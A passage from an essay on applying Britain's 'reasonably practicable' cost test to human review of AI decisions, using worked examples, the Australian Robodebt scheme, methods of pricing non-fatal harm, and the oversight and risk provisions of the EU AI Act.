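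Part of the case for treating removal more strictly is arithmetic. Suppose the chemical company will use its current AI system for one more year. Reviewing the 90,000 medium-risk scans costs £2.25 million and prevents harm worth £1.02 million. Recruiting and training a team to do the reviews would cost another £1 million.

| Company's position | Cost of having reviews | Cost ÷ benefit | Result if F = 3 |
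|---|---|---|---|
| Has never had a team | £3.25 million | 3.2 | May refuse |
| Has a team and wants to dismiss it | £2.25 million | 2.2 | Must keep it |
| Had a team but let it leave | £3.25 million | 3.2 | May refuse by calculation, but not under Oil & Gas UK's rule |

The company that already has a team cannot count the money it has spent on training, so it may have to keep reviewers it would not have had to hire. This difference is smaller for human review than for most equipment, because most of the cost is wages. A short remaining life for the AI system also matters less. If the system had six months left, both the wages and the benefit would halve, and the ratio for an existing team would stay at 2.2.

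A rule against reverse ALARP changes the result in the last row. Oil & Gas UK's reason for the rule is not entirely convincing, since a company may have installed more than the law required. If a nervous manager has every scan checked, that does not prove that checking every scan is good practice. The better reason is that, without such a rule, a company could let its safeguards decay and then argue that restoring them would cost too much. For example, it could stop replacing engineers who leave, wait until the team was too small to function, and then claim that the cost of a new team was grossly disproportionate.

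Fairness also supports a higher F for removing reviewers, but not an outright ban. Dismissing them imposes a new risk on the people who work and live near the pipes, who may have accepted the AI system only because someone was checking it.

### Does a strict rule freeze old practice?

The obvious reply is that AI systems change much faster than pipes. Suppose a new version of the chemical company's system makes a tenth as many harmful errors. Reviewing the 90,000 medium-risk scans still costs £2.25 million but now prevents only 0.045 deaths, or one death for every £50 million, so the ratio rises from 2.2 to 22. If the company had to keep these reviews just because it once had them, it would be paying for protection that the new system already provides.

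A ban on removing human reviewers could also give a company a reason to start with as few as it could defend, just when the system's error rate is least certain. HSE accepts temporary measures offshore, such as extra management controls, while an operator puts a permanent remedy in place. A company could likewise treat early human review as a temporary measure and write down at the start what evidence would justify reducing it.

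HSE's examples of acceptable relaxation suggest a sensible distinction between changes in risk and changes in a company's finances. Discovering that a substance is less toxic means that the risk is lower than people thought, and a proven improvement in an AI system is similar. A rise in engineers' wages or a bad year for profits doesn't change the risk. A company should be able to reduce its reviews if the risk has fallen, but doing so should be much harder if only its budget has. This is stricter than the ordinary test, which counts higher wages as an increase in the cost of review. The stricter approach seems justified for small changes in price, which would otherwise let companies reopen the question every year. If the cost of review rose tenfold, refusing to reconsider it would be hard to defend.

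The company also needs the right evidence that the risk has fallen. Suppose its engineers used to find 50 bad pipes a year among the riskiest 10,000 scans, and now find five. If a bad pipe has a 1 in 100 chance of killing someone, there are two very different explanations:

| Explanation | Bad pipes the system passes | Share the engineers catch | Deaths prevented | Deaths remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
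| The system has improved | 10 | 50% | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| The engineers have stopped paying attention | 100 | 5% | 0.05 | 0.95 |

The ratio of cost to benefit is 2.2 in both cases, so with F at 1 or 2 the company could use the same calculation to justify dismissing the engineers. That would be reasonable if the system had improved. If the engineers had become inattentive, the company would be ignoring a much better option, because restoring their old detection rate would prevent another 0.45 deaths, worth just over £1 million. The company cannot tell from the log of corrections which of these happened, so it has to slip scans of pipes with known defects into the engineers' normal work and see how many they catch.

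### When is human review good practice?

Once human review counts as relevant good practice, a company needs more than a favourable ratio of costs to benefits to avoid it. ONR says nobody should use cost-benefit analysis to reject relevant good practice unless the alternative is demonstrably equivalent or better. For existing plant, however, HSE's *Assessing compliance with the law in individual cases* applies current good practice only as far as the law requires.

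In the weld study, a hybrid of an AI system and an inspector would beat the inspector on cost alone for most real welds. But if inspection by a qualified person is already good practice for those welds, the company would instead have to show that the hybrid misses no more dangerous defects than the inspector does. The AI system passed two of the 64 cracked welds in the test, so it fails against the perfect inspector that the study assumes, however much money it saves. It might well do as well as real inspectors, but the company would have to test them to find out.

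Many firms are in this position when they bring in AI, because a person did the work before. Good practice may specify in detail who should examine a weld, even if it doesn't cover the review of AI outputs. An inspector may see what a firm calls "adopting AI without human review" as removing a human safeguard.

For tasks that no person used to do, human review has to earn its status. ONR ranks the sources of good practice by the weight they would probably carry in court. Approved Codes of Practice come first, followed by regulators' guidance, other written sources such as industry standards, and finally unwritten but well-established practice. Only the approved codes have a special legal status: a defendant who ignored one must show that it complied with the law in some other way. The rest is regulatory policy, and a court may disagree with the regulator about what was reasonably practicable.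 (Some laws require human oversight directly, whatever the industry's practice.)

A few unusually careful firms do not set the standard for everyone else. But HSE's guidance on design says that when some firms achieve a higher standard, inspectors may reasonably ask the others whether it has become good practice. Human review could therefore spread from a few firms to a whole industry without any new law.

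### If a whole industry drops it

The process could also run backwards. Suppose most chemical companies have engineers review risky scans, but no code or standard mentions these reviews. One company stops and saves £250,000 a year. Its competitors follow, and after five years nobody does the reviews. If good practice were what firms usually do, the baseline would have disappeared without anyone showing that the reviews were unnecessary.

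HSE's principles partly guard against this, because they state that duty-holders should not assume a universal practice in their industry is good practice or reduces risks as low as reasonably practicable. An inspector could therefore ask each company to justify the missing reviews from first principles. With the original risks, reviewing the riskiest 10,000 scans has a ratio of 0.22, so every company that had stopped reviewing them would fail the test, however many others had stopped too.

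A court might be more forgiving. In the Baker case about hearing loss, the majority of the Supreme Court judged the factories partly by the standards of their time. A company that had followed industry practice could make a similar argument, and the argument would be harder to answer if the industry had abandoned human review gradually and no official had objected.

Removing the reviewers also removes evidence of what the AI system misses. If nobody checks the scans it passes, the bad pipes it missed go unnoticed until one bursts. The engineers lose their skills or move to other work, which makes review more expensive to restore. After ten years, a company might honestly calculate that the cost of restoring it would be grossly disproportionate to the risk, even though the industry had created the high cost and nobody had measured the supposedly low risk.

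An accident could quickly reverse the calculation. HSE notes that after a disaster or a public inquiry, measures that once seemed grossly disproportionate may no longer seem so. By then people will have died, and there may be few engineers left who can do the work.

Writing the practice down makes this kind of erosion harder, because a firm has to argue against a published standard instead of a fading habit. The standard should specify what evidence would justify less review, or firms will keep paying for checks that better systems have made pointless. It could also require each firm to keep checking a sample. If the chemical company reviewed a random 1,000 of its 10,000 riskiest scans, it would spend £25,000 a year. At the original error rate, the sample would contain about ten bad pipes that the system had passed, and the engineers would find about five of them, enough to show that stopping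 the other 9,000 reviews was a mistake.

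## What if the harm is not a death or an injury?

Many consequential AI decisions concern benefits, credit, jobs, asylum or detention, and mistakes in them seldom kill anyone. If a benefits office uses an AI system to decide whose payments to stop, an error may leave a family unable to pay its rent. The review inequality still requires a money value for that harm, H. The VSL doesn't provide one, and there is no equivalent figure for a wrongly stopped benefit.

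An analyst can use a price that officials apply to another kind of harm, or calculate how bad the harm would have to be to justify review.

### Borrowed prices

HSE estimates that a work injury causing seven or more days' absence costs society £45,600 on average. Of this, £28,300 is for lost quality of life and £17,300 for financial costs such as lost output. A case of work-related ill health with the same length of absence costs £51,100. For shorter absences, both figures fall to about £1,300. These values could apply to a wrong decision that makes somebody ill, for example with depression. They suit benefit claimants poorly, because they are based on absence from work and many claimants have no job.

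Government departments also price health directly, using the quality-adjusted life year (QALY). The usual value in British appraisal is £70,000 per QALY in 2020/21 prices, according to the Regulatory Policy Committee's *How should Government choose between different life-saving policy options?* (2025). If a wrongly stopped payment reduced someone's health from 90% to 80% of full health for six months, the loss would be 0.05 QALYs, or £3,500. NICE, which decides whether treatments are good value for the health service, was using £20,000 to £30,000 per QALY in 2025. At those values, the same loss would be valued at £1,000 to £1,500.

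Someone wrongly refused a loan loses no QALYs if they stay healthy. The Regulatory Policy Committee notes that QALYs can miss effects on dignity and independence, and can undervalue treatments for disabled people who may never reach full health. This is a serious weakness for decisions about disability benefits.

A broader measure is the wellbeing year (WELLBY), a one-point change in one person's life satisfaction, on a 0-to-10 scale, for one year. HM Treasury's *Wellbeing guidance for appraisal background paper reviewing methods and approaches* sets a central value of £13,000 per WELLBY. The OECD's *The WELLBY well-being valuation method in the United Kingdom* gives the price year as 2019 and the range as £10,000 to £16,000. The bottom of the range is meant to be consistent with the QALY value, and the top comes from research on what people would pay for greater life satisfaction.

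*The C-WELLBY* (2025), a paper on measuring children's wellbeing, gives the value as £15,920 in 2024 prices. This still seems to be the latest figure. When an MP asked in June 2026 whether the Treasury would update its wellbeing guidance, the Chancellor pointed to the 2021 version and announced no new one (Westminster Brief, *Green Book Wellbeing Guidance*, 2026).

Researchers estimate how events affect people from statistical links between life satisfaction and circumstances, rather than by asking them directly. They find, for example, that unemployed people are less satisfied than people in work, even after allowing for their lower income. The WELLBY can therefore capture part of the harm of wrongly losing a job beyond the lost wages. However, it misses any harm that the victim doesn't know about. If an AI system rejects someone's job application because of their ethnicity, they might never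 find out, and would then report no change in life satisfaction.

Courts and ombudsmen also put a monetary value on harm, but only after it has happened. Their awards depend on what a claimant can prove and which losses the law recognises, as well as on how much the person suffered.

### Losses that cancel out

A claimant whose payment is wrongly withheld loses a known sum, but HM Treasury's *The Green Book 2026* (2026), the government's appraisal manual, treats the underpayment as a transfer from the claimant to the government. The government gains what the claimant loses, so society as a whole is no worse off. Read literally, this means that a benefits office that wrongly withheld £1,000 would leave out the £1,000 and count only the side effects, such as distress and the staff time needed to correct the mistake.

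Weighting by income is one way to correct this, because £1,000 matters more to a poor household than to a rich one. HM Treasury gives a formula:

welfare weight = (national median income ÷ group's median income)^1.3

If claimants have half the national median income, their weight is 2^1.3, or about 2.46. Their £1,000 loss then counts as £2,460. Subtracting the government's £1,000 gain leaves a net harm of £1,460.

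Another approach is to ignore the government's gain. HM Treasury recommends a similar rule for fraud, in which the fraudster's profit doesn't offset the public's loss. It doesn't extend the rule to official errors, but the same reasoning applies to a review floor. The ALARP test weighs one party's risk against another party's sacrifice, and a duty-holder could hardly defend a harmful mistake by counting the money it kept as a benefit.

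| Treatment of a £1,000 underpayment | Harm without income weights | Harm with income weights |
|---|---|---|
| Government's gain cancels the loss | £0 | £1,460 |
| Government's gain ignored | £1,000 | £2,460 |

Recruitment raises a similar problem. If an AI system wrongly rejects the best applicant, that applicant loses a salary, but somebody else gets the job, so the country may lose only the difference in how well the two would have done it.

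### Robodebt

We can test these measures on a real failure, Australia's Robodebt scheme. It used simple arithmetic, not AI, but it issued debts based on the results without an adequate human check. Between July 2015 and November 2019, the government took people's annual income from tax records, spread it evenly over the year, and compared it with the income they had reported each fortnight while on benefits.

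Suppose a woman earned A$26,000 in six months of work, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the next six months, correctly reporting no income. Her earnings average A$1,000 a fortnight over the year. The system would apply that average to every fortnight she was unemployed and calculate that she had been overpaid. Unless she could explain the discrepancy, she would owe a debt. In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), Justice Murphy of the Federal Court of Australia found that officials should have seen this problem, since many claimants have casual or intermittent work.

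Before the Robodebt scheme, officers manually reviewed about 20,000 of the most suspicious files a year, according to the public inquiry's report (reproduced in barnoldlaw, 2023). Taking people out of the process let the department raise as many debts in a week as it previously had in a year (Information Age, *Crude and cruel shameful robodebt findings laid bare*).

The Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026) gives the official figures. The government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people, an average of roughly A$4,070 each. It collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them and later refunded the money. It paid A$112 million under a first settlement, and in June 2026 the court approved up to A$475 million more in compensation.

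The table applies each measure to these numbers, converting at about two Australian dollars to the pound. The assumptions about illness, health and life satisfaction are invented, because the official findings include no measurements of these effects.

| Measure | Basis | Average per person |
|---|---|---|
| Money collected | A$751 million from 381,000 people | A$1,970 |
| Compensation | A$587 million across 433,000 people | A$1,360 |
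| HSE's value for ill health, human cost only | 1 person in 100 becomes ill | A$550 |
| QALY | 1 person in 10 loses 0.05 QALYs | A$700 |
| WELLBY | Everyone loses half a point of life satisfaction for three months | A$4,000 |

Adding these rows together would count some of the harm twice, because an illness reduces both health and life satisfaction, and the compensation is partly for distress. The WELLBY figure is the highest because it includes a modest effect on everyone, while the health measures include only people who became ill.

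Compensation is a poor guide to harm. Under the first Robodebt settlement, more than half of recipients got less than A$300 and a quarter got less than A$50, according to Money magazine's *What you need to know about the Robodebt report*. The total then rose more than fivefold, although the harm had been just as great at the time of the first settlement. The increase came after the inquiry uncovered documents about what officials knew, which allowed the claimants to allege deliberate or reckless misuse of public office.

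The new scheme offers A$1,750 without further evidence to people who paid money they did not owe, and A$1,000 to some others who can show a loss. People can instead ask for an individual assessment, which caps the award for a recognised psychiatric illness at A$50,000, or about £25,000. That cap is below HSE's average human cost for a case of ill health with a long absence, which is £27,700. Only about 125,000 people registered for the new settlement (SBS).

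### What can and cannot be priced

| Harm from Robodebt | Can it be priced? |
|---|---|
| Money collected | Yes, from government records |
| Interest on loans people took out to pay | Yes, if someone collects the figures |
| Illness | Roughly, once the number and severity of cases are known |
| Distress | Very roughly, with a survey of life satisfaction |
| Deaths | Yes, as a small risk estimated in advance |
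| A demand with no legal basis or explanation | No |
| Loss of trust in government | No accepted price |

Deaths belong in the table because the court referred to many documented cases of deaths connected to a Robodebt. At HSE's value, a 1 in 100,000 risk of death adds about £23 to the expected harm of each wrong debt. That figure can help an agency plan its checks, but it does not measure a bereaved family's loss. Justice Beach, who approved the 2026 settlement, said that "no monetary compensation could ever be adequate" for the suffering.

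The harm from wrongly refused credit is fairly easy to price if the borrower finds a more expensive loan elsewhere, and harder if they have to abandon a business. A wrong asylum decision can send someone back to torture or death. An analyst could price the risk of death, but would still have no figure for living in fear or being separated from a family. People who are detained lose wages and often their health, and none of the measures above includes a separate value for liberty.

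### Break-even analysis

An agency may not need a price if it can say whether the harm is above or below a certain level. Rearranging the review inequality, and assuming that review adds no harm of its own, gives the break-even harm:

H* = c ÷ (F × q × d)

Suppose a review costs £25, 2% of decisions are harmfully wrong, and reviewers catch half of those. A hundred reviews cost £2,500 and correct one harmful error on average. With a disproportion factor (F) of 1, review is worthwhile if a wrong decision does at least £2,500 of harm. That threshold falls to about £830 if F is 3, and £250 if F is 10.

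HM Treasury calls this kind of figure a switching value and recommends it for benefits that analysts cannot price. They calculate what the benefit would have to be worth for a proposal to break even, then explain whether that is likely. The borrowed prices are useful here because they turn an abstract sum into something people can judge:

| Harm that would justify review | F = 1 (£2,500) | F = 3 (£830) |
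|---|---|---|
| One-point fall in life satisfaction | Lasting 8 weeks | Lasting just under 3 weeks |
| Loss of time in full health | 13 days | 4 days |
| Chance of ill health with a long absence from work | 1 in 20 | 1 in 61 |

If an AI system wrongly stops a family's only income for two months, most people would probably agree that the harm exceeds every entry in the table. The benefits office should then pay for the reviews without calculating the harm more precisely. If the system wrongly delays a £20 payment by a day, the harm is clearly too small to justify review. The method is least helpful between these extremes, as with the £1,000 underpayment. In that case, F = 3 requires review under every treatment except the one that cancels the loss completely, while F = 1 requires it under none.

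The analysis still depends on the error rate and the detection rate. If only 0.2% of decisions were harmfully wrong, the break-even harm at F = 1 would be £25,000, so an agency could avoid reviews by understating its errors.

Review would clearly have been justified for Robodebt. Every one of these debts lacked a proper legal basis, so q was 1. If a A$50 review had caught half of them, the break-even harm at F = 1 would have been A$100, a tenth of the smaller fixed payment. At that price, reviewing all 433,000 cases would have cost about A$22 million, while the government will spend up to A$60 million just to administer the new settlement. The public inquiry estimated the scheme's net cost at A$565 million, according to the *Transcript by The Hon Bill Shorten MP*.

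These reviews would have worked only if staff could reject income averaging. A reviewer who checked the arithmetic but accepted the method would have caught nothing, so d would have been zero. The better safeguard under the hierarchy of controls was to stop using averaging as proof of a debt.

### The objection from rights

Suppose a benefits office overpaid a man by £500 and its AI system has calculated the debt correctly. Reviewing the decision would prevent no error, so the review has no value under the cost test. Many people would still say the office should tell him why it wants the money and listen to his answer before collecting it.

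On this view, the state owes a hearing and reasons to each person it makes a decision about, whether or not either changes the result. Providing them shows that the state must justify itself to that person, and lets the person take part in a decision about their own life. Savings for other people do not remove this obligation, just as a court must hear a defendant's evidence even if most defendants are guilty.

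Justice Murphy's 2021 judgment supports part of this argument. He called it "fundamental" that a debt should have a proper basis in law before the state asserts it, and he did not make this depend on what checking would cost. He also stressed that many claimants were vulnerable and that the government had far more information and resources than they did. Recalculation showed that some people who received Robodebts owed at least as much as the government had collected, so a cost test would count little financial harm to them. If the objection from rights is correct, the government still wronged them by demanding money without a legal basis.

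The cost test also gives less protection to people with less to lose. With a 2% error rate and a 50% detection rate, a possible £100 loss justifies only £1 of review at F = 1, although £100 may be a family's food for the week. Income weights reduce this problem but do not remove it. Teichmann argues in *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* that harms such as discrimination and lost privacy are hard to quantify, and that deciding how much of them is acceptable takes political and ethical judgment as well as technical analysis.

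### The reply from limited budgets

Defenders of the cost test can answer that review budgets are limited, so agencies make trade-offs whether or not they admit it. Suppose an office makes 100,000 decisions a year and has £1 million for reviews. It could check 40,000 files at £25 each or hold 4,000 interviews at £250 each. If it promised everyone an interview, the queue would grow, and people waiting for their first payment would suffer most.

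Courts sometimes accept this reasoning. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the US Supreme Court considered whether the government had to hold a hearing before it stopped a man's disability benefits. The court weighed his interest, the risk of error and the likely value of extra safeguards against the burden they would place on the government. It decided that the government could hold the hearing afterwards.

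The reply is strong when people apply to the state for help, because a slow, expensive process can hurt the applicants it is supposed to protect. It is weaker when the state starts the process. The Australian government chose how many people to accuse of owing money, and if it could not afford to hear them all, it could have accused fewer. Limited money may justify a cheaper hearing, such as a phone call, without justifying the absence of any hearing.

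### A mixed rule

These arguments are compatible with a two-part rule. Everyone would have a fixed entitlement that the agency could not refuse because of cost, and the gross disproportion test would determine how much further review the agency had to provide.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended much of what the fixed part would need. It said that people affected by automated decisions should have a clear path to review, and that departments should explain in plain language how the automation works. It also said that the agency should give people ample opportunity to challenge a debt before referring it for recovery, and should not collect a disputed debt unless the law expressly allows it.

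The entitlement should also include reasons for the individual decision. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* reports that Robodebt letters did not explain why or how a debt had arisen, and for some periods gave no phone number. UTS's *Reflections on Government Robodebt Royal Commission response* notes that without an explanation, people could not tell whether the debt was wrong, so they had great difficulty challenging it.

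Suppose a benefits office plans to reduce 100,000 people's payments, and 2,000 of these decisions are harmfully wrong. It tells each person its reasons and waits a month before acting. In that month, 5,000 people ask for a review, including 1,000 of the 2,000 whose decisions are harmfully wrong. Each review costs £100 because the reviewer speaks to the claimant, and reviewers correct 80% of the errors they see. The right to a review therefore costs £500,000 and corrects 800 decisions.

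The office then applies the cost test to the 95,000 people who did not reply. It can check their files for £25 each and catch half of the errors. It knows that mistakes are more common for people with irregular incomes:

| People who did not ask for a review | Decisions | Harmful errors | Break-even harm, F = 1 | Break-even harm, F = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irregular income | 10,000 | 500 | £1,000 | £333 |
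| Regular income | 85,000 | 500 | £8,500 | £2,833 |

If a wrong decision does about £2,000 of harm, the office must check everyone with an irregular income, even if F is 1. These checks cost £250,000 and correct 250 decisions. The office need not check the other files if F is 1 or 3, but it must if F is 10.

At £2,000 per error, the reviews people ask for would pass the cost test as a group, since they prevent £1.6 million of harm for £500,000. The entitlement to a review matters most for someone who disputes a £40 reduction. The review costs more than they could get back, but the office is not allowed to refuse it for that reason.

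The cost test protects people who do not challenge a decision. Robodebt required people to disprove debts they were accused of owing, and treated a failure to reply as grounds for raising a debt. People who are ill, have moved house or cannot find old payslips are likely to miss a deadline, so a right to ask for review does little for them. An agency should therefore estimate q from a random sample that includes unchallenged decisions.

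Somebody still has to decide what the fixed entitlement includes, and cost will affect that decision. A ten-minute phone call is cheaper than an hour-long interview, but it may be too short for someone who needs an interpreter. Under the mixed rule, a legislature or regulator would set this minimum entitlement openly and in advance, so an agency could not reduce it for people whose losses looked small.

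## Do AI laws use this test?

The European Union's AI Act does not contain the gross disproportion test, and its main rules on risk and human oversight do not mention cost. Most of its duties apply to "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in hiring, policing, asylum decisions and access to essential services. The Act distinguishes the provider, who develops a system, from the deployer, who uses it. A benefits office that bought an AI system to decide claims would be a deployer.

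The high-risk duties do not apply yet. An amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by their own EU safety laws, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026). These dates are 16 and 12 months later than planned. The amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), explains that compliance had become more burdensome than expected because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

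### What providers must do about risk

The European Commission's *Article 9*, which reproduces the amended text, requires the provider to manage risk throughout a system's life. The provider must identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, then adopt "appropriate and targeted" measures against them. Two tests determine how much is enough:

- The provider must eliminate or reduce the identified risks through design and development "in as far as technically feasible".
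- The remaining risk, from each hazard and overall, must be "judged to be acceptable".

The provider must also test the system against probability thresholds set in advance, but the Act does not say what those thresholds should be.

Suppose that a benefits system makes 2,000 harmful errors a year, and that each does about £2,000 of harm. Its developer could improve it in three ways:

| Improvement | Errors prevented a year | Harm prevented | Yearly cost | Cost ÷ benefit |
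|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrain it on people with irregular incomes | 500 | £1 million | £200,000 | 0.2 |
| Add a second model to check the first | 200 | £400,000 | £1 million | 2.5 |
| Build separate models for rare kinds of claim | 50 | £100,000 | £2 million | 20 |

Ordinary cost-benefit analysis requires only the first improvement. The ALARP test requires the first two, whether F is 3 or 10. If cost is irrelevant to what is "technically feasible", the developer must make all three. Even then, 1,250 harmful errors a year remain, and the developer has to judge whether that is acceptable.

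### How the wording changed

The European Commission, the EU's executive body, proposed a stricter-sounding rule in 2021. The European Parliament then suggested a softer one, and the final text took something from each:

| Version | Reducing risk through design | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| Commission's draft | "As far as possible" | "Judged acceptable" |
| Parliament's amendments | "As far as technically feasible" | "Reasonably judged to be acceptable" |
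| Final Act | "In as far as technically feasible" | "Judged to be acceptable" |

In *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act*, Fraser and Bello y Villarino (2023) argued that the Commission's draft was unworkable because a developer can always add one more safeguard. They preferred the Parliament's version and suggested ALARP as a possible compromise. They said that risk managers already understood ALARP and that its extra weight on safety suited the EU's preference for precaution.

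Their best evidence comes from medical devices. In 2010 the Commission objected to an international standard that treated "as far as possible" as similar to ALARP. The standards body ISO then clarified that manufacturers selling in Europe had to reduce every risk as far as possible, regardless of economic considerations. The organisations that certify devices complained that they no longer knew when a manufacturer could stop reducing risk. Some consultants advised their clients to put the economic analysis in a separate document. A rule against considering cost may therefore just lead companies to hide their calculations.

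The final Act dropped "as far as possible", which partly answers this criticism, but "technically feasible" is hardly more forgiving if taken literally. Fraser and Bello y Villarino thought other references to reasonableness would need to soften the phrase, and the final Act kept only some of those. For example, a provider need consider only risks that it can reasonably reduce through design or technical information, but the word "reasonably" is missing from the judgment about what risk is acceptable.

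### Can ALARP be read into the final Act?

Teichmann thinks the EU AI Act does use this test. On this reading, the Act's outright bans correspond to the unacceptable band of risk, and its high-risk systems to the middle band, where the ALARP duty applies.

The Act's wording gives this reading only limited support. The bans cover types of use, such as social scoring, regardless of their measured risk. Teichmann also relies on a clause in Article 9 about achieving "an appropriate balance" when implementing safeguards. That clause concerns the combined effect of the Act's requirements, for instance when correcting a bias makes a system less accurate, and does not mention money. Elsewhere, the Act still uses "as far as possible" about systems that learn from their own outputs. Teichmann treats this phrase as equivalent to ALARP, an interpretation the Commission rejected for medical devices.

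A better argument for Teichmann's reading is the Act's reference to the "state of the art", meaning the methods that competent developers generally use at the time. This standard works rather like relevant good practice in British safety law, and it rises as methods improve. A safeguard that hardly any company can afford is unlikely to become common, so cost can influence what the Act requires without being mentioned in it.

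The drawback is that the industry then has a large say in how much safety is enough. Fraser and Bello y Villarino give the example of Google, which announced in 2023 that it would "recalibrate" the level of AI risk it accepted to keep up with OpenAI. Google may have been too cautious before, but commercial pressure is not a good reason to think so.

### The case for ordinary cost-benefit analysis

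An economic argument also supports reading Article 9 as if F were 1. In the standard economic model of negligence, people have to take a precaution only if it costs less than the harm it prevents. Supporting innovation is one of the Act's stated aims, and a stricter rule could stop companies from developing useful systems. A provider could count any loss of usefulness as a cost of a safeguard. It might also accept more remaining risk from a system that diagnoses cancer than from one that decides staff bonuses.

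This would probably be a sensible policy for harms that can be reliably priced, but it is a strained reading of the text. The Parliament proposed that providers weigh safeguards against a system's benefits, but the final Act does not include this. Medical device law, by contrast, refers explicitly to the balance of benefit and risk.

The 2026 amendment is further evidence against it. It bans AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent. If a provider did not intend its system to do this, but such use is foreseeable, the provider can avoid the ban by having "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. The European Union was therefore willing to write a reasonableness test into the Act, but it did not add one to the rule on acceptable risk.

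### Rights that cost may not override

The strongest objection to both readings is that Article 9 covers fundamental rights as well as safety. Under Article 52 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, any limit on a right must have a basis in law, respect the essence of the right, and be a necessary and proportionate way to serve a public interest or protect other people's rights. Saving a developer money does not obviously serve either purpose. In Kutz-Bauer, a 2003 case about part-time work for older public employees in Germany, the European Court of Justice held that budgetary considerations alone could not justify sex discrimination.

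Teichmann accepts part of this. If bias remaining in a system led to systematic discrimination, it would probably be unacceptable because it conflicted with a right. On that view, it would not matter whether removing the bias cost 2 or 200 times the value assigned to the harm.

However, the objection is much more convincing for a known fault than for an unknown one. A developer that knows its system rejects qualified women should fix or withdraw it, whatever the price. But a developer that has found no such fault could keep testing indefinitely, and the right to equal treatment does not determine when it has tested enough. Deciding when to stop seems to require some weighing of cost, and the Act allows for this by covering only known or reasonably foreseeable risks.

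By August 2027 the Commission has to issue guidance on how companies can combine Article 9 with risk procedures under other EU laws, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. This may not settle the dispute, because how to combine procedures is a separate question from how much risk is acceptable.

### How much human oversight does the Act require?

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, the people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret and override its outputs, and stop it. Oversight must be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". The provider must enable all this "as appropriate and proportionate", the only phrase in these general rules that might let a company argue about cost.

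None of this creates a general duty to check each decision before it takes effect. *Human oversight of AI systems*, a legal analysis from In Principle, distinguishes three models. A person can take part in every decision, monitor the system as it runs, or control only whether and how an organisation uses it. The Act clearly requires the first model in only one case, remote biometric identification, which includes recognising people's faces from a distance. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it.

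A cost test could easily lead to a different result. If each person independently catches 90% of false matches, the first check prevents 90% of the harm and the second only another 9%. At equal cost, the second check therefore has ten times the ratio of cost to benefit. If the ratio were 0.5 for the first check, it would be 5 for the second, and an organisation with F at 3 could refuse the second check under a cost test, although Article 14 requires it.

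The two-person rule does not apply in policing, migration, border control or asylum if EU or national law treats it as "disproportionate". Legislators make that judgment, so a police force cannot exempt itself by showing that it is short of staff. Another provision, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 26*, bars police from taking a decision with adverse legal effects on someone based solely on a match from recorded footage.

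It is not obvious that deployers must oversee other high-risk systems at all. They must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. But as *In Principle* points out, no provision states directly that a deployer must ensure oversight. A deployer could argue that the Act regulates only who oversees a system if the deployer chooses to have it overseen.

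In Principle rejects that argument. The instructions must describe oversight measures, so a deployer that follows them must carry those measures out. The Act's preamble also treats oversight as necessary, and some deployers must describe their oversight arrangements in a fundamental rights impact assessment. This seems right, since letting deployers skip oversight would defeat the purpose of making providers build it in.

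The amount of oversight still depends heavily on the provider's instructions. If the instructions for a benefits system only called for an official to monitor its overall error rate, the office might comply without anyone reading any files. In the earlier benefits example, the cost test required a check on every claimant with an irregular income who had not asked for a review, even with F at 1. A law that does not mention cost can therefore require less human review than one that does.

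### The Commission's case against Britain

The Commission took Britain to court over this test in March 2005. An EU directive of 1989 requires employers to ensure workers' safety and health "in every aspect related to the work", but Britain had limited its version of this duty with the words "so far as is reasonably practicable".

The Commission argued that the clause excused employers who could show that a safety measure would have been grossly disproportionate to the risk. According to Thompsons' *Commission of the European Communities v United Kingdom*, a summary by a trade union law firm, the Commission said this conflicted with the directive's preamble, which states that purely economic considerations should not take priority over workers' safety. Britain replied that the Commission was in effect demanding no-fault liability, under which an employer is responsible for an accident even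 if it could not reasonably have done more. Eurofound's *European court ruling employers duty regarding health and safety* adds that Britain also argued that the directive required employers to provide a safe workplace, but not to compensate workers for accidents.

The European Court of Justice ruled for Britain in *Commission of the European Communities v United Kingdom* (2007), case C-127/05. It held that the directive did not impose no-fault liability. It also found that the Commission had not explained clearly enough what the employer's duty involved, apart from liability after an accident. The Commission had therefore failed to prove that the British clause did not meet the directive's requirements.

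The judgment is sometimes used to support reading ALARP into EU law, because it shows that a strictly worded safety duty can coexist with a national test of reasonable practicability. But the court did not decide that EU law contains a gross disproportion test, or that weighing safety against money is always acceptable. The Commission lost partly because it argued its case badly. The ruling also concerned a directive, which each country puts into its own words. The AI Act applies directly in every member state, so a country cannot simply add "so far as is reasonably practicable" to Article 9.

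### Where British safety law already covers AI

In Britain, the ALARP duty already applies to AI whenever its use at work creates a risk to health or safety. Section 2 of the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 protects a firm's employees, such as the crew who work beside the chemical company's pipes. Section 3 protects other people affected by the firm's activities, such as the chemical company's neighbours.

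The duties cover risks to health as well as explosions. If a warehouse's AI system sets shifts and targets that exhaust the staff, the employer must reduce the risk to their health so far as is reasonably practicable. Having a manager check the rotas might do this, but limiting the hours that the system can assign would probably be cheaper and more reliable.

HSE shares enforcement with other bodies. ONR covers nuclear sites, local authorities cover most shops and offices, and in England the Care Quality Commission leads on patient safety. A hospital's diagnostic AI could therefore come under a duty with an ALARP test without HSE inspecting it.

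These duties do not cover decisions that threaten only someone's income or rights, but data protection law fills part of this gap.

### A right to a person, whatever the cost

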